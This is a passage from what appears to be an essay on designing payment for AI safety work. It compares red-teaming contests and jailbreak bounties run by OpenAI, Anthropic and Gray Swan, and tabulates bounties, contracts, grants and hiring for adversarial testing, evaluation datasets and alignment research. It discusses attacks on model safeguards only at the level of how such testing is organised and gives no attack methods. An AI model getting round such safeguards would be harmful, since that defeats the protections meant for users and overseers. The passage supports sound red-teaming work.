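OpenAI had already tried something like the second design with its 2022 ChatGPT Feedback Contest, which received 1,500 entries for 20 prizes of $500 in credits. A researcher told Levermore that the entries gave more examples of known problems but revealed no new kinds of failure, and that other forms of testing had been more useful. The researcher mostly blamed the contest's design and recommended asking each entrant for several examples of one problem. OpenAI had spent only 1% to 10% as much time on the contest as on outside red teaming and audits of GPT‑4, so a modest result isn't surprising.

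Levermore expected contests judged by precise rules to attract more skilled people than contests judged by a panel, and later organisers have mostly used precise rules. Anthropic and OpenAI set fixed lists of forbidden questions for their jailbreak bounties, and Gray Swan lists the misbehaviour that counts. OpenAI's gpt-oss challenge did use a panel, but its planned prizes of $50,000 were five times the largest that Levermore had suggested for a contest judged that way.

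Levermore ranked invited testing last, but it has become common for the most dangerous subjects. He thought companies were unlikely to give contestants special access. Anthropic has since let contestants attack unreleased filters, and Gray Swan's private contests sometimes use models without safeguards. Gray Swan's public contests come closest to Levermore's first choice, because an outside organiser tests several companies' models at once. However, they mostly measure whether safeguards fail, while he wanted people to look for dangerous abilities that nobody had noticed.

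His advice to publish safe submissions by default has had less influence. Anthropic and Gray Swan have published detailed results, but OpenAI keeps the findings of its biology bounty secret. No company has offered $1 million for a jailbreak, so his idea that very large prizes would attract top specialists hasn't been tested.

Levermore also relayed a proposal by Adam Gleave, the head of FAR.AI. A contestant would describe a kind of failure they expected to find, and the organiser would name a prize before the contestant did the work. This helps when the buyer can't list every failure in advance but can recognise a promising idea. The UK AI Security Institute's scheme for evaluation tasks later worked in a similar way.

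### A choice for each kind of work

The right payment for a test dataset can depend on what the buyer already believes. *Brave New Data* (2026) models an expert who looks for evidence that settles a question for the buyer. Unexpected evidence is the most likely to change the buyer's decision, but experts have less reason to look for something they probably won't find. Suppose checking an answer costs an expert $50 and always settles whether it is right. If 80% of the answers are right, a reward of $62.50 for each confirmation covers the cost on average. A buyer who pays only for proof of an error has to offer $250. The expected payment is the same, but paying only for errors gives the expert no reason to check answers that look right.

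The table applies these arguments to the three kinds of safety work. It assumes that the buyer has already used the best AI tools it can get and can afford to check whatever people send.

| Work | Best choice | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial testing: new attacks on a public model | Bounty or multi-prize contest | The buyer can rerun each attack, and outsiders try things that staff don't |
| Adversarial testing: an unreleased model or confidential safeguards | Contract, with a bonus for findings | Testers need private access, and the buyer needs a record of failed attacks too |
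| Adversarial testing: repeated checks of every new version | Hire | Knowledge of the system saves time on each version |
| Evaluation datasets: writing questions and tasks | Contract with experts, with some pay held back until an audit | Every item has to be sound, and the buyer needs to choose the subjects |
| Evaluation datasets: errors in a finished test | Bounty | One good source or counterexample can prove an error |
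| Evaluation datasets: hidden questions and regular updates | Hire | Fewer people see the questions, and the scoring stays consistent |
| Alignment research: a stated theorem, a counterexample or a program with a computable score | Contest or bounty | Checking is cheap, and the buyer doesn't need to know who can solve it |
| Alignment research: a promising but uncertain proposal | Grant | The researcher needs money before the work, and a negative result may still be useful |
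| Alignment research: an open-ended problem | Hire | The buyer can't specify the result or measure progress well enough to pay for it directly |
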